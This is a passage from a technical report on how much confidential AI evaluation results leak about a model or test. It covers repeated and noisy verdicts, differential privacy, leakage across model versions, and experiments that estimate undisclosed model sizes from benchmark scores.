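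How much repeated tests reveal depends on where the noise is added. If an enclave adds noise to the score and then compares it with the threshold, the pass probability depends on the score, so repeated tests gradually reveal the score. If the enclave compares first and then flips the verdict at a fixed rate, all models above the threshold share one pass probability and all models below it share another. Even a million runs can then reveal only the true verdict, which is one bit. Parties who want to add noise should therefore add it to the verdict.

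The same counting works for releases with more than two values. Adding the maximum leakage from each result gives a limit of 23.2 bits for ten results on a five-band scale. If the rounds are independent runs of one test, only the number of results in each band matters. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini give the formula for the number of possible sets of counts in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*. Ten results have 1,001 possible sets, so the limit falls to 9.97 bits. For 100 runs, the limit is 22.1 bits, compared with 232 by addition.

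### How quickly repeated runs reach the limit

The flipped verdict is an example of a more general result. Boreale and colleagues consider an attacker who watches many independent runs of a system with a fixed secret and then makes one guess. They group secrets that have identical rows in the channel, because the attacker could not tell them apart after any number of runs. If every secret is equally likely, the leakage approaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups as the number of runs grows.

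That number can be much smaller than the number of secrets. Their example is RSA, an encryption system whose software can leak information about its private key through its running time. A common defence, called blinding, randomises the message so that the attacker doesn't know what the software is processing. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, found that blinding slows the leak but that the complete information still comes out eventually. Boreale and colleagues worked out how much that is, assuming that the running time for a given message depends only on how many 1s the key contains. A 1,024-bit key can contain from zero to 1,024 of them, which makes 1,025 groups, so unlimited timings would leak only about 10 of the key's 1,024 bits.

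Fresh test questions work much as blinding does here. They hide the tester's exact inputs from outsiders and add noise, but the noise averages out. In the long run, the model's protection depends on how many different models have identical score patterns. Reporting bands adds protection only if those models all have the same chance of landing in any given band. A model with a true success rate of 61% will land in the upper band slightly more often than one with 60%, so enough repeated tests will distinguish the two.

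The remaining question is how many repeats are enough. Wu and colleagues prove that leakage approaches its limit exponentially fast, and that the rate depends on a quantity called *Chernoff information*, which measures how easily repeated results can tell two secrets apart. To get a feel for it, take the two rows of the pass/fail channel. For each result, multiply the two probabilities and take the square root, then add up the answers:

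√(0.9 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.784

This total measures how much the rows overlap, from 0 if they have no possible result in common to 1 if they are identical. The exact definition allows the rows to have different weights and uses the weights that give the smallest total, which is 0.783 here. Chernoff information is minus the logarithm of that smallest total, or 0.35 bits in this example.

Each independent round multiplies the overlap by the same factor. In the long run, the gap between the leakage so far and its limit therefore shrinks to about 78% of its previous size with every round. When a secret has more than two values, the pair of distinct rows with the smallest Chernoff information determines this rate, because that pair is the last one the observer can tell apart. The rate is the same for mutual information and maximal leakage, although the choice between them matters a lot for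 a single release. Rameshwar and Weinberger (2024) find similar exponential convergence for the capacity of communication channels that deliver many noisy copies of each symbol.

The slowest pair may matter very little, though. In an example by Boreale and colleagues, two secrets have rows that differ by only one part in 100,000, and one of the two has a prior probability of one in a billion. After 350 observations, the attacker's chance of error is already within 1% of two in a billion. Reducing it to its final value of one in a billion would take many billions more observations. Almost everything worth knowing could therefore leak long before the error reaches its theoretical limit.

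These theorems also describe the long run better than they estimate leakage over ten rounds. Wu and colleagues report that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate numbers of observations. Boreale and colleagues apply their bound to Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it between random members of a group. In their example with 20 users, a corrupt member who detects someone has a 46.8% chance of detecting the true sender and a 2.8% chance of detecting each of the others. Their bound guarantees less than a 1% chance of a wrong guess after 1,000 repeats with the same sender, but a direct calculation from the same probabilities shows that 23 repeats are enough. For a small test with a known channel, the parties should calculate the leakage directly.

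Some unlucky sequences of results also leak far more than the average. Two fails in a row would raise the probability of "small" from 5% to 72% for the observer who began 95% sure of "large". That is a pointwise leakage of 3.85 bits, although such a sequence occurs only about 3% of the time. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) studies how pointwise measures of this kind grow with repeated observations.

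### A tighter limit for yes-or-no secrets

The results on repeated runs assume that the tester repeats one test whose channel is known. A tester who changes the test in light of earlier results breaks that assumption. Issa and Wagner, in *An Adaptive Composition Theorem for Maximal Leakage for Binary Inputs*, a 2022 conference paper, prove a limit that allows for such changes when the secret has two possible values. If round *i* leaks at most *l*ᵢ, whatever the earlier results were, then

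total leakage ≤ log (2 − (2 − e^l₁) × (2 − e^l₂) × … × (2 − e^lₙ))

The logarithm is natural, so the leakages are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Using the base-2 logarithm and replacing e with 2 gives the leakages in bits.

For ten rounds of 0.1 bits each, every bracket equals 2 − 2^0.1, or 0.928. The product of the ten brackets is 0.475, so the theorem limits the total leakage to log₂(2 − 0.475), or 0.61 bits. An observer who starts with even odds can then be right at most 76% of the time. Adding the rounds would instead give 1 bit, which would allow that observer to learn the secret for certain.

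The worst case in the proof is a release that states the secret with some probability and is otherwise blank. Issa and Wagner show that, for a two-valued secret, anyone who has such a release can imitate any other release with the same maximal leakage by adding their own randomness, so no release with the same leakage can be more useful to the observer. At 0.1 bits per round, the worst-case release has a 7.2% chance of stating the secret each round. Over ten rounds, the chance of seeing the secret at least once is 52.5%, and an observer who sees ten blanks can still guess.

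Because these blank-or-reveal rounds are independent, a tester can reach the leakage limit without adapting to earlier results. Adapting cannot push the leakage past that limit.

Two kinds of noise that leak the same amount in one round can leak different amounts over many. Flipping one verdict in four and replacing half of all verdicts with "no result" both leak 0.58 bits in a single round. After ten rounds, an observer who started with even odds guesses wrong about one time in 20 if the enclave flips verdicts, but only one time in 2,048 if it withholds them. Issa and Wagner prove more generally that, for a given single-round leakage about a two-valued secret, symmetric flipping approaches full disclosure most slowly in the long run and withholding approaches it fastest.

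Their limit covers only two-valued secrets. One part of the proof works for any number of values, but another does not. With two values, a small leak means that the two rows must overlap, but with more, a release can leak little and still rule some values out completely, as a single noiseless threshold does.

The threshold search shows that blank-or-reveal releases do not always leak the most over repeated rounds. For a secret with 1,024 possible values, a blank-or-reveal release that leaks one bit would state the secret about one time in a thousand, and ten such rounds would leak about 3.45 bits in total. The threshold search also leaks one bit per round, but it leaks 10 bits in ten rounds. Any general theorem would have to allow for this case, where the total equals the sum of the leakage from each round. For larger secrets, the parties can therefore use the smaller of that sum and the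 size of the secret in bits as the limit on total leakage.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy instead limits how much any one result can shift the odds between two possible inputs. It was originally designed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised release is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of every possible result differs by at most a factor of e^ε. A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely without that person's data.

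Under the composition rule, two releases with limits ε₁ and ε₂ are together (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The probabilities of independent results multiply, and so do the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ that bound how much those probabilities can change. The rule also holds if someone chooses the second query after seeing the first answer, as long as the second release meets its limit whatever that answer was.

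To protect a whole model, the parties would treat it as a single record and apply the limit to any two models. This is local differential privacy, the measure from the previous section. Issa and colleagues show that their guessing framework can interpret it as well as maximal leakage. If no probability in a column is more than e^ε times another, then each column's maximum is at most e^ε times the entry in any chosen row. That row adds up to 1, so the column maximums add up to at most e^ε. A release that meets the limit therefore has a maximal leakage of at most ε nats, or 1.44ε bits. If the secret has *M* values, the same reasoning gives a tighter limit:

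log₂ (*M*e^ε / (*M* − 1 + e^ε))

The reverse does not hold, since a noiseless pass/fail verdict leaks only one bit but has no finite ε.

The sum is more accurate for differential privacy than for maximal leakage. If an enclave flips one verdict in four, each verdict multiplies the odds by 3 in one direction or the other. Ten matching verdicts multiply them by 59,049, exactly as addition predicts, and this happens about 6% of the time. Odds can grow without limit, whereas the chance of a right guess stops at 100%. For this test and a two-valued secret, the methods compare as follows:

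| Method | Ten-round figure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Adding maximal leakage | 5.85 bits | A limit on each round that holds after any earlier results |
| Size of the secret | 1 bit | A full list of the secret's possible values |
| Issa and Wagner's theorem | 0.999 bits | The same limits on each round, and a two-valued secret |
| Exact calculation | 0.93 bits | A known channel and independent rounds |
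| Differential privacy | 15.85 bits, for the largest possible shift in the odds | Noise in every round that keeps every result possible |

The last row describes the worst possible sequence of results, while the other rows average over all sequences. Wu and colleagues also note that they start from known probabilities, whereas composition theorems for differential privacy consider the worst probabilities consistent with each round's limit.

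Hiding one question in a test this way takes much less noise than hiding a model's score. Replacing one question in a test of 1,000 changes the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so noise that averages about one point makes the release 0.1-differentially private for each question. Even a developer who knew the other 999 questions would learn at most 0.14 bits about the last one from one release, and at most 1.44 bits from ten. The guarantee is much weaker for the test as a whole, because changing all 1,000 questions could shift the odds by a factor of e^100, which only limits the leak to 144 bits. Rounding the noisy score to a whole percentage leaves 101 possible results, which gives a far better limit of 6.66 bits.

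The parties can sometimes get a lower total than simple addition gives by accepting a small probability that the guarantee fails. Under the standard "advanced composition" rule, the main term of the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of one in a million, 100 rounds give a total ε of 6.3 instead of 10. For ten rounds, the same formula gives 1.8, which is worse than the 1.0 from addition, so the rule would help little with only a handful of tests.

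## How leakage carries over from one model version to the next

The limits on repeated tests assume that the model stays the same, but developers keep replacing their models. A new version may differ in size, training and abilities, so it has different secrets to protect, but these are usually related to the old version's. Developers often make a new version by training the old one further, and even a team that starts from scratch tends to reuse much of its data and many of its methods. Anyone who has seen the old version's results therefore knows something about the new version before it is tested.

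### Twelve versions and one test

Suppose a developer finishes a new version every month for a year, and a tester gives each one the same noiseless pass/fail test. Mestel (2019) proves in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that when chance plays no part, the leakage is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of different result sequences the observer could see.

If 12 model versions are unrelated, their results can form any of 4,096 sequences of passes and fails, so up to 12 bits can leak. If the versions are identical, they all pass or all fail, so at most one bit can leak.

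Suppose capability never falls, so once a version passes, every later one passes too. Each possible sequence is then some number of fails, from zero to 12, followed by passes. There are 13 such sequences, so the results can leak at most log₂ 13, or 3.70, bits.

Those 3.70 bits reveal when the model crossed the threshold. Suppose the observer initially considers all 13 sequences equally likely, and the first seven versions fail and the eighth passes. The seven fails together leak 1.12 bits, and the pass leaks 2.58 bits because it leaves only one of the six remaining sequences. The last four passes leak nothing, since the observer could already predict them. A rival who knows the month of the crossing can compare it with the developer's job adverts or purchases of computing power and guess what caused the improvement.

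More detailed results leak more under the same assumptions:

| Format of each result | Unrelated versions | Result never falls | Identical versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 12 bits | 3.70 bits | 1 bit |
| One of five bands | 27.9 bits | 10.8 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Whole-number percentage | 79.9 bits | 52.0 bits | 6.66 bits |

The middle column assumes that capability on a test never drops, but it can drop when a developer adds safeguards or makes a cheaper model. Allowing for one drop, at any point in the year, raises the number of possible pass/fail sequences from 13 to 299 and the limit from 3.70 bits to 8.22. Noise can also break the assumption, because a model near the threshold might pass one month and fail the next.

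The low figure also holds only if the threshold stays fixed. If the tester raises the threshold after every pass, each new version could pass or fail regardless of how earlier versions did, and the limit goes back to 12 bits.

The gap in leakage between unrelated models and models that never get worse widens as versions accumulate. After 100 versions, unrelated models could have leaked 100 bits through pass/fail results, while models that never get worse could have leaked only 6.66 bits. Mestel shows that leakage from a system with no randomness and a finite memory grows either in proportion to time or no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of time, and calls the first case "dangerous" and the second "safe".

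### Secrets that change while someone watches

*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, 2014) gives a general model of a secret that changes over time. At each time step, a rule that may involve chance produces the current secret from what has happened so far. The observer then chooses an input and sees an output. At some point the observer stops watching and acts on a guess, and a gain function scores the result. The measure of leakage is the expected gain of the best possible observer.

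The observer may want to learn the current secret, a past one, the whole history, or the rule that produces the secrets. The rule could be the most valuable to a rival AI company, because knowing how a developer improves its models would help to predict future versions. In *Towards the Quantification of Information Leakage for Dynamic Secrets*, Tannus (2022) develops separate measures for what an output reveals about a secret and about the strategy that produces it.

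Mardziel and colleagues illustrate their model with a drug dealer who hides a stash in one of eight places and moves it at random every four steps. At each step, the police can watch one place and see whether the stash is there. Suppose they have checked three places without success by step three, and must raid somewhere by step five. A raid now would succeed one time in five. Waiting looks foolish, because the stash moves at step four and makes all three checks worthless. But at step five the police can check one more place, which has a one in eight chance of being right, and if it isn't they can pick one of the other seven. Their overall chance is

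1/8 + (7/8 × 1/7) = 1/4

so they do better to wait.

Moving the stash protects the dealer on any particular day, because each move makes what the police have learned about its location out of date, but it does not protect him from police who can choose when to raid. If they check three places in every four-step period and raid only after they have seen the stash, they have a three-in-eight chance of finding it in each period and about a 90% chance of finding it within five periods.

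Using earlier results to choose what to check next also helps. In a variant, the police learn from each check whether the stash is east or west of the place they watch. After three checks, police who adapt, as in the threshold search, are certain to find it, while police who follow a fixed order have at most a 50% chance.

The most surprising of these experiments varies how often the secret changes. The stash is now on one of 24 floors in one of five buildings. Each floor belongs to a different gang, and each gang moves its stash between buildings in its own fixed pattern, always on the same floor. The police can see which building the stash is in but not which floor. If it never moved, they could watch forever and still have only a 1 in 24 chance of picking the right floor. Each move reveals more of the pattern, which identifies the gang and therefore the floor. If the police never miss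 a sighting, they need four observations when the stash moves at every step and 20 when it moves at every fifth. So frequent updates could hurt a developer whose improvements follow a recognisable pattern, even though each update replaces the secret.

### What the difference between two scores reveals

Comparing two versions' scores can clearly reveal a change in training that is nearly undetectable from either score alone. Suppose a rival wants to know whether a developer used a new training method on its second version. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, and knows that the method adds exactly five points. It considers every whole-number score from 40 to 79 equally likely for the first version.

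The first score alone reveals nothing about the method. The second alone raises the rival's chance of guessing the method correctly only from 50% to 56%, because a score of 65 could come from a model that started at 65 or one that started at 60. With both scores, the rival can subtract one from the other and identify the method with certainty. Separately, the scores leak 0 and 0.17 bits, but together they leak a full bit, much as the reversed verdict and the log of coin flips did.

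The comparison between versions is less precise because scores depend partly on which questions happen to be chosen. If each version answers 100 fresh questions and scores around 60%, the rival can tell whether the developer used the method about 64% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that rises to about 87%. Using the same questions for both versions usually makes the comparison more precise, because much of the variation due to question choice cancels out.

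Reporting only bands helps limit leakage between versions. If the enclave releases scores in 20-point bands without adding noise, a five-point improvement moves the model into a higher band only a quarter of the time, so the rival has a 62.5% chance of guessing correctly.

### Leakage about a model that nobody tested

If two model versions are alike, a test of one also leaks information about the other. *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum* (Smith, 2014) shows how to calculate this leakage. One table gives the probability of each value of the tested version's secret for each value of the untested version's secret. A second table, the channel, gives the probability of each test result for each value of the tested version's secret. Multiplying the first table by the second produces a channel from the untested version's secret to the test result.

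Take the original pass/fail test, which large models pass nine times in ten and small ones three times in ten. Suppose that each new version has an 80% chance of being the same size as the one before, and that only the first version ever takes the test. If the second version is large, the chance that the first one passed is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. If it is small, the chance is 42%. An observer who starts with even odds can therefore use the old result to guess the new version's size correctly 68% of the time. The effect fades as more versions follow:

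| Versions since the test | Right guesses about the latest version | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.68 bits |
| 1 | 68% | 0.44 bits |
| 2 | 60.8% | 0.28 bits |
| 3 | 56.5% | 0.18 bits |
| 5 | 52.3% | 0.07 bits |

The developer may not know how similar its versions are in the ways that matter to a rival, but the limit that Alvim and colleagues proved for indirect leaks also applies to untested models.

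Bordenabe and Smith (2016), in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, prove that asking how much a release might reveal about some unknown related secret is equivalent to asking how useful it might be to an observer with an unknown goal, which is what g-leakage measures. They also give techniques for finding tighter limits when the parties know how likely each value of each secret is, even if they don't know how the secrets are connected.

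Differential privacy can also fail to account for connections between people's records. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes an attack that used friendships on the social network Gowalla to infer users' sensitive locations from differentially private answers. Treating each model version as a separate record would be a similar mistake, because the ε limits for near-identical versions add up as they do for one model.

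### Scoring the result that actually came out

After a surprising result, such as the eighth version's pass, the parties may want to know how much that one result revealed. Bielova shows in *Dynamic Leakage* (2016) that an obvious method, comparing the observer's uncertainty before and after the result, can produce nonsense. In her example, a secret has three possible values with probabilities of 87.5%, 6.25% and 6.25%. A program prints "a" for the most likely value and "b" for the other two. An observer who sees "b" has ruled out the most likely value, but the remaining two are equally likely. Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the calculated leakage is −0.33 bits, as if the observer had lost information.

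In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) trace the problem to using the observer's old beliefs both to choose a guess and to judge how good it was. Before the program ran, the observer's favourite guess seemed to have an 87.5% chance of being right, but in the run that printed "b" it had no chance.

Their measure separates these purposes. They imagine two colluding observers, Bob and Alice, and only Alice has seen the result. Each makes their best guess, and the measure scores both guesses using Alice's updated beliefs. The leakage is how much better Alice's guess scores than Bob's, which is never negative. With a scoring rule based on entropy, Bob's uncertainty in Bielova's example is 4 bits and Alice's is 1, so the result leaked 3 bits.

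The same correction applies to the rival who was 95% sure that a model was large and then saw it fail twice. That rival now thinks "small" is 72% likely, so its confidence in its best guess has dropped by 23 percentage points. By the new measure, Alice would guess "small" and be right 72% of the time, while Bob would still guess "large" and be right 28% of the time. The two fails therefore raised the rival's chance of guessing correctly by 44 percentage points. After a single fail, both would still guess "large", so the leakage for a rival with one guess would be zero.

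Unlike pointwise maximal leakage, this measure lets the parties specify what the observer wants. Soares and colleagues suggest using such measures in monitors that track a program's leakage as it runs and can stop the program. An enclave could contain such a monitor, but the monitor would have to assume a prior, and stopping the program would itself reveal information, as blocking a result does.

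Extra noise can also make a single run reveal more. Soares and colleagues imagine a health database that answers a yes-or-no question correctly two-thirds of the time, and engineers who add a second step that changes half of all "yes" outputs to "no". Suppose the truth is "no", but the first step outputs "yes" and the second changes it to "no". Someone who saw only the final output would guess correctly, while someone who saw the first output would not. The second step still reduces leakage on average, which is what matters when the parties choose a procedure in advance.

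### Can a new version reset the budget?

The two parties could agree on a *disclosure budget*, an upper limit on total leakage. They might be tempted to reset the running total to zero whenever the developer replaces its model.

If the new version's secrets are independent of the old version's, old test results don't help an observer guess them. Even a fairly strong connection may not matter much if the new version is tested too. In the example where size carries over 80% of the time, an observer with only the new result guesses the new version's size correctly 80% of the time. Adding the old result doesn't improve this, because the best guess follows the new result whatever the old one was. The old result helps only when size carries over more than five times in six. When size carries over 95% of the time, adding the old result raises the observer's accuracy to 84%.

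But the rule fails badly in the twelve-version example. If capability never falls, then once the eighth version has passed, everyone knows the ninth would pass too. A fresh budget would record zero leakage about the ninth version even though its verdict is already public.

Resetting the budget for each version also fails to protect secrets that outlast any one model. A developer may use the same training methods for years, and each version's results can reveal more about them. With a budget of five bits per version, twelve versions could leak up to 60 bits about those methods, if the methods are complex enough. This may be the most important objection for a developer, since rivals could apply what they learn to their own models.

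Information about a new secret can also reveal something about the old one, even when the two differ. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) compares two people who must change a password chosen from three letters. Lax picks any letter at random, possibly the same one again, while Strict has to pick a different letter. A snoop then learns one letter that is not the new password. For Lax, this reveals nothing about the old password. For Strict, it raises the chance of guessing the old password from a third to a half, which matters if Strict still uses it on another account. Similarly, a new model built to be better than the last one depends on it, so information about the new model may reveal something about the old one, which customers may still be using.

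A leak about a secret can matter even after the secret is replaced. *Abstract Hidden Markov Models* (2017) notes that information about an overwritten value may reveal something about another secret connected to it. In *Reasoning about distributed secrets*, Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues later studied programs that update some secrets and leave others unchanged. A developer does much the same when they retrain a model but keep its architecture.

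A reset is therefore safe only if the new version's secrets are independent of the old ones, given everything else the observer knows, and nothing revealed by the old results still needs protecting. Only the developer could judge this, and explaining its reasons to the tester might reveal some of the training methods it wants to hide.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a new version. If every small update counts, a budget of one bit per version is almost no limit. With ten nearly identical versions, a tester could run the ten-step threshold search and find which of 1,024 capability levels the model has. Refilling the budget on a fixed date would have the same problem, since the passage of time alone does not change the secrets.

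The safer approach is to treat the whole series of versions as one secret and keep a single running total of leakage. The additive limit then holds however the versions relate to each other. But the total may greatly overstate the real amount, as it would for twelve identical models, and the budget may run out while the tests are still needed.

The evaluator's test stays the same when the model changes, so new versions give the developer a way to study it. If the developer retrains a model only on chemistry and the score jumps, it learns that the test probably rewards chemistry and can use that to choose the next change. The budget for leakage about the test should therefore carry over between model versions, and could start again only if the evaluator replaced the test with an unrelated one.

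## Experiments that infer a model's hidden properties from its scores

The channels in the examples so far used invented numbers, but researchers have measured how well real scores reveal one secret, the size of a model. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which many leading developers don't disclose. It largely determines what a model costs to run, so a rival who knew it could estimate how far the developer could cut its prices. The experiments used ordinary access to the models, without enclaves, but a tester could ask the same questions of a model inside an enclave.

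### Estimating size from obscure facts

A model can calculate a sum, but it can reliably give the year a small museum opened only if it stored that fact during training. Each parameter can store a limited amount of information. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports published estimates of about 1.4 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that has stored more obscure facts therefore probably has more parameters.

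In April 2026, Bojie Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, turned this idea into a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP). It has 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). The tiers are based on six models of increasing ability. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers.

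Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. (These figures come from a later revision of the test.) Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score. The fit has an R² of 0.910, which means that differences in size, on a logarithmic scale, account for 91% of the variation in scores. Reading the fitted line backwards turns a score into an estimate:

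size in billions of parameters = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9)

A score of 70%, for instance, suggests about 760 billion parameters.

Li tested the line by removing each model in turn, refitting the line to the other 92 and using it to estimate the removed model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%.

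Reasoning tests are much worse than IKP at revealing a model's size, because developers keep finding ways to make small models reason better. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two points a month, so a given score could come from a large old model or a small new one. IKP scores at a fixed size barely changed between September 2023 and June 2026. Across the same 30 models, size explained 52% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores and 90% of the variation in IKP scores.

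### Where the size estimates go wrong

IKP gives no credit for refusals, so a model that refuses often looks smaller than it is. It estimates about 892 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but only about 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. The later Opus models also refuse far more questions, so Anthropic probably didn't shrink its model by three-quarters. Differences in training also affect the estimates. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scores like a model with 18 billion, while NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B has 70 billion but scores like one with 490 billion.

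The estimates are least reliable for the largest models whose sizes are undisclosed. Li's first version, which deducted points for wrong answers, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a replication, found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although his paper said it did not, and that 131 of the 1,400 questions had ambiguous or incorrect answers. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

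Li replied that his method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He then stopped deducting points and dropped 89 faulty questions. His revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimates vary this much because GPT-5.5 scores higher than nearly all the open models, so a small change in the line's slope changes its estimate a lot. Among the open models, the link between facts and size held in the replication, although removing the zero floor lowered the R² from 0.917 to 0.815.

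### Converting the result into bits

The 72% success rate can be turned into g-leakage, which scores an observer by a chosen goal. Suppose a rival's goal is to guess the model's size to within a factor of two. Before the test, the rival knows only that the model has between 1 billion and 10 trillion parameters, and it considers each tenfold range equally likely. This *log-uniform* prior covers four tenfold ranges.

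A guess of 100 billion would succeed for any true size from 50 to 200 billion. That is a fourfold range, which takes up log₁₀ 4, or 0.602, of a tenfold range. The rival's chance of success before the test is therefore

0.602 / 4 = 0.1505

If it then sees the score and uses Li's line, its chance rises to 0.72, so the leakage is

log₂ (0.72 / 0.1505) = 2.26 bits

This assumes that the success rate for open models also holds for the model under test, which is doubtful above a trillion parameters or if the model refuses many questions. It also assumes that the rival uses only the estimate from the line, and a rival who combined the score with other clues might do better.

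The choice of prior and goal matters as well. A rival who already knew that the model had at least 100 billion parameters would gain less from the score, assuming the same success rates:

| Range before the test | Success means within | Chance before | Chance after | g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 trillion | a factor of two | 15% | 72% | 2.26 bits |
| 1 billion to 10 trillion | a factor of three | 24% | 86% | 1.85 bits |
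| 100 billion to 10 trillion | a factor of two | 30% | 72% | 1.26 bits |
| 100 billion to 10 trillion | a factor of three | 48% | 86% | 0.85 bits |

These figures are all small. A single grade on a five-band scale can leak up to 2.32 bits, so a limit that allowed one such grade would also allow everything in the table. Code that sorted models perfectly into five bands by size would let the rival succeed 75% of the time, slightly more often than with Li's test. With seven bands, the rival would always succeed.

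Scores can therefore give away a valuable secret in very few bits. A rival who wants to estimate a model's running costs needs only a rough parameter count, which has far fewer possible values than the exact count. To keep even the rough count secret, a developer would need to limit what the scores reveal to well below two bits, or have some assurance that the test does not measure size.

### Estimating size from famous books

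Another way to estimate a model's size is to test how well it remembers texts that nearly every developer includes in its training data, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Since most models have trained on these texts, differences in recall should mostly reflect how much they can store. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts and asked for the next word. For each text and fragment length, he recorded the model's accuracy and how far it exceeded the model's accuracy on obscure recent works. This produced 444 numbers per model and took 123,000 prompts.

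Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then reduces each profile to the weighted average that best separates the models, and a fitted curve converts that average into a size. Nikolić tested this on 19 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size, every estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size.

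That is higher than Li's 72%, but the 19 models only range from 8 to 405 billion parameters. With a log-uniform prior over that range, a blind guess would succeed 35% of the time, so even a method that always succeeded would reveal only 1.5 bits. Nineteen models are also too few to show that the method would always succeed.

Many large models are instead *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nikolić claims only a lower bound on their size. He takes half the estimate from the curve and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats at recalling the texts, then reports the larger figure. The bound was correct for all 16 mixture-of-experts models with known sizes, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Li's method of testing obscure facts works better for these models, because they score slightly above dense models with the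 same total number of parameters.

A lower bound on a model's size reveals more when the bound is higher. Nikolić estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters. If this bound is right, it rules out most of the range from 1 billion to 10 trillion on a logarithmic scale and raises a rival's chance of guessing the size within a factor of two from 15% to 44%, a gain of 1.6 bits. His bound for GPT-5.4 mini is only 12 billion, which raises the chance from 15% to 21%, a gain of 0.5 bits.

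### What each method needs from the release

Li's estimate needs only one percentage score. Rounding that score to a whole number would do little to help the developer hide the model's size, because a difference of one percentage point corresponds to a difference in size of only about 16%.

Nikolić's method appears to need 444 numbers, but a tester whose code runs inside the enclave could do the arithmetic there and release only the final estimate. The tester could even release just a yes or no for each comparison with a dense model. Nikolić's 19 dense models have 13 different sizes, so if the comparisons were always right, a threshold search would need only four answers to find where a new model falls among them. In his trials, when the method identified one dense model as larger than another, it was correct about 90% of the time.

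Besides its size, a model's answers can suggest whether it shares weights with another model. Li also compared the wrong answers that different models gave to rare questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share most of their weights. For models from different companies, the median was zero. GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1 agreed on fewer than 10%, so OpenAI may have retrained the model or substantially changed it. These comparisons often rest on only a few dozen questions, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the conclusions. Still, a developer might have to disclose whether a new version is substantially a new model to justify resetting a disclosure budget, and a tester who receives the answers could estimate this without asking.

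### What an ordinary test score reveals

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 relate to training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training them. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning that is more typical of model evaluations than questions about museums or *Alice in Wonderland*.

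Compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance across all the models, and the company that made the model explains another 14%. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of compute from the score would be within a factor of two only about 37% of the time. On a specialised mathematics test, the efficiency gap was 186-fold, so the estimate would be even less accurate.

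The same score may reveal more to a rival who already knows how much compute the developer used, perhaps from its chip purchases. That rival can compare the score with what other developers achieve with similar resources and see how efficient the developer's training methods are. Those methods may be worth more to the rival than the compute figure, and better public information about chips would make the score a more accurate guide to them.

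### Why later scores may add little

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a second score usually repeats some of the information in the first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured this overlap in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had published scores.

They found that the table is close to *rank two*, meaning that after subtracting each benchmark's average, two numbers per model and two per benchmark can reproduce most of the remaining differences. In one part of the table with no missing scores, covering 11 models and seven benchmarks, two factors explained 91% of the variation. The main factor is general capability. The other separates models that are relatively strong at coding and long documents from those relatively strong at competition mathematics and web search.

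Their program, BenchPress, uses this pattern to fill in missing scores. It first rescales percentages so that a change from 98% to 99% counts for more than a change from 50% to 51%. It then estimates each missing score from the model's average and the benchmark's average, adds a correction from the two-factor pattern, and converts the result back into a percentage. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the program's median error in predicting them was 4.6 points.

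Predicting a new release is a stricter test, because the program can learn only from models that came out earlier. For 27 new releases, the median error was 9.20 points after one known score, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten. These figures somewhat understate the error in the later predictions, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. The same problem affects Zeng and Papailiopoulos's finding that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest to within 3.93 points. They also chose those five using the same table on which they measured the error.

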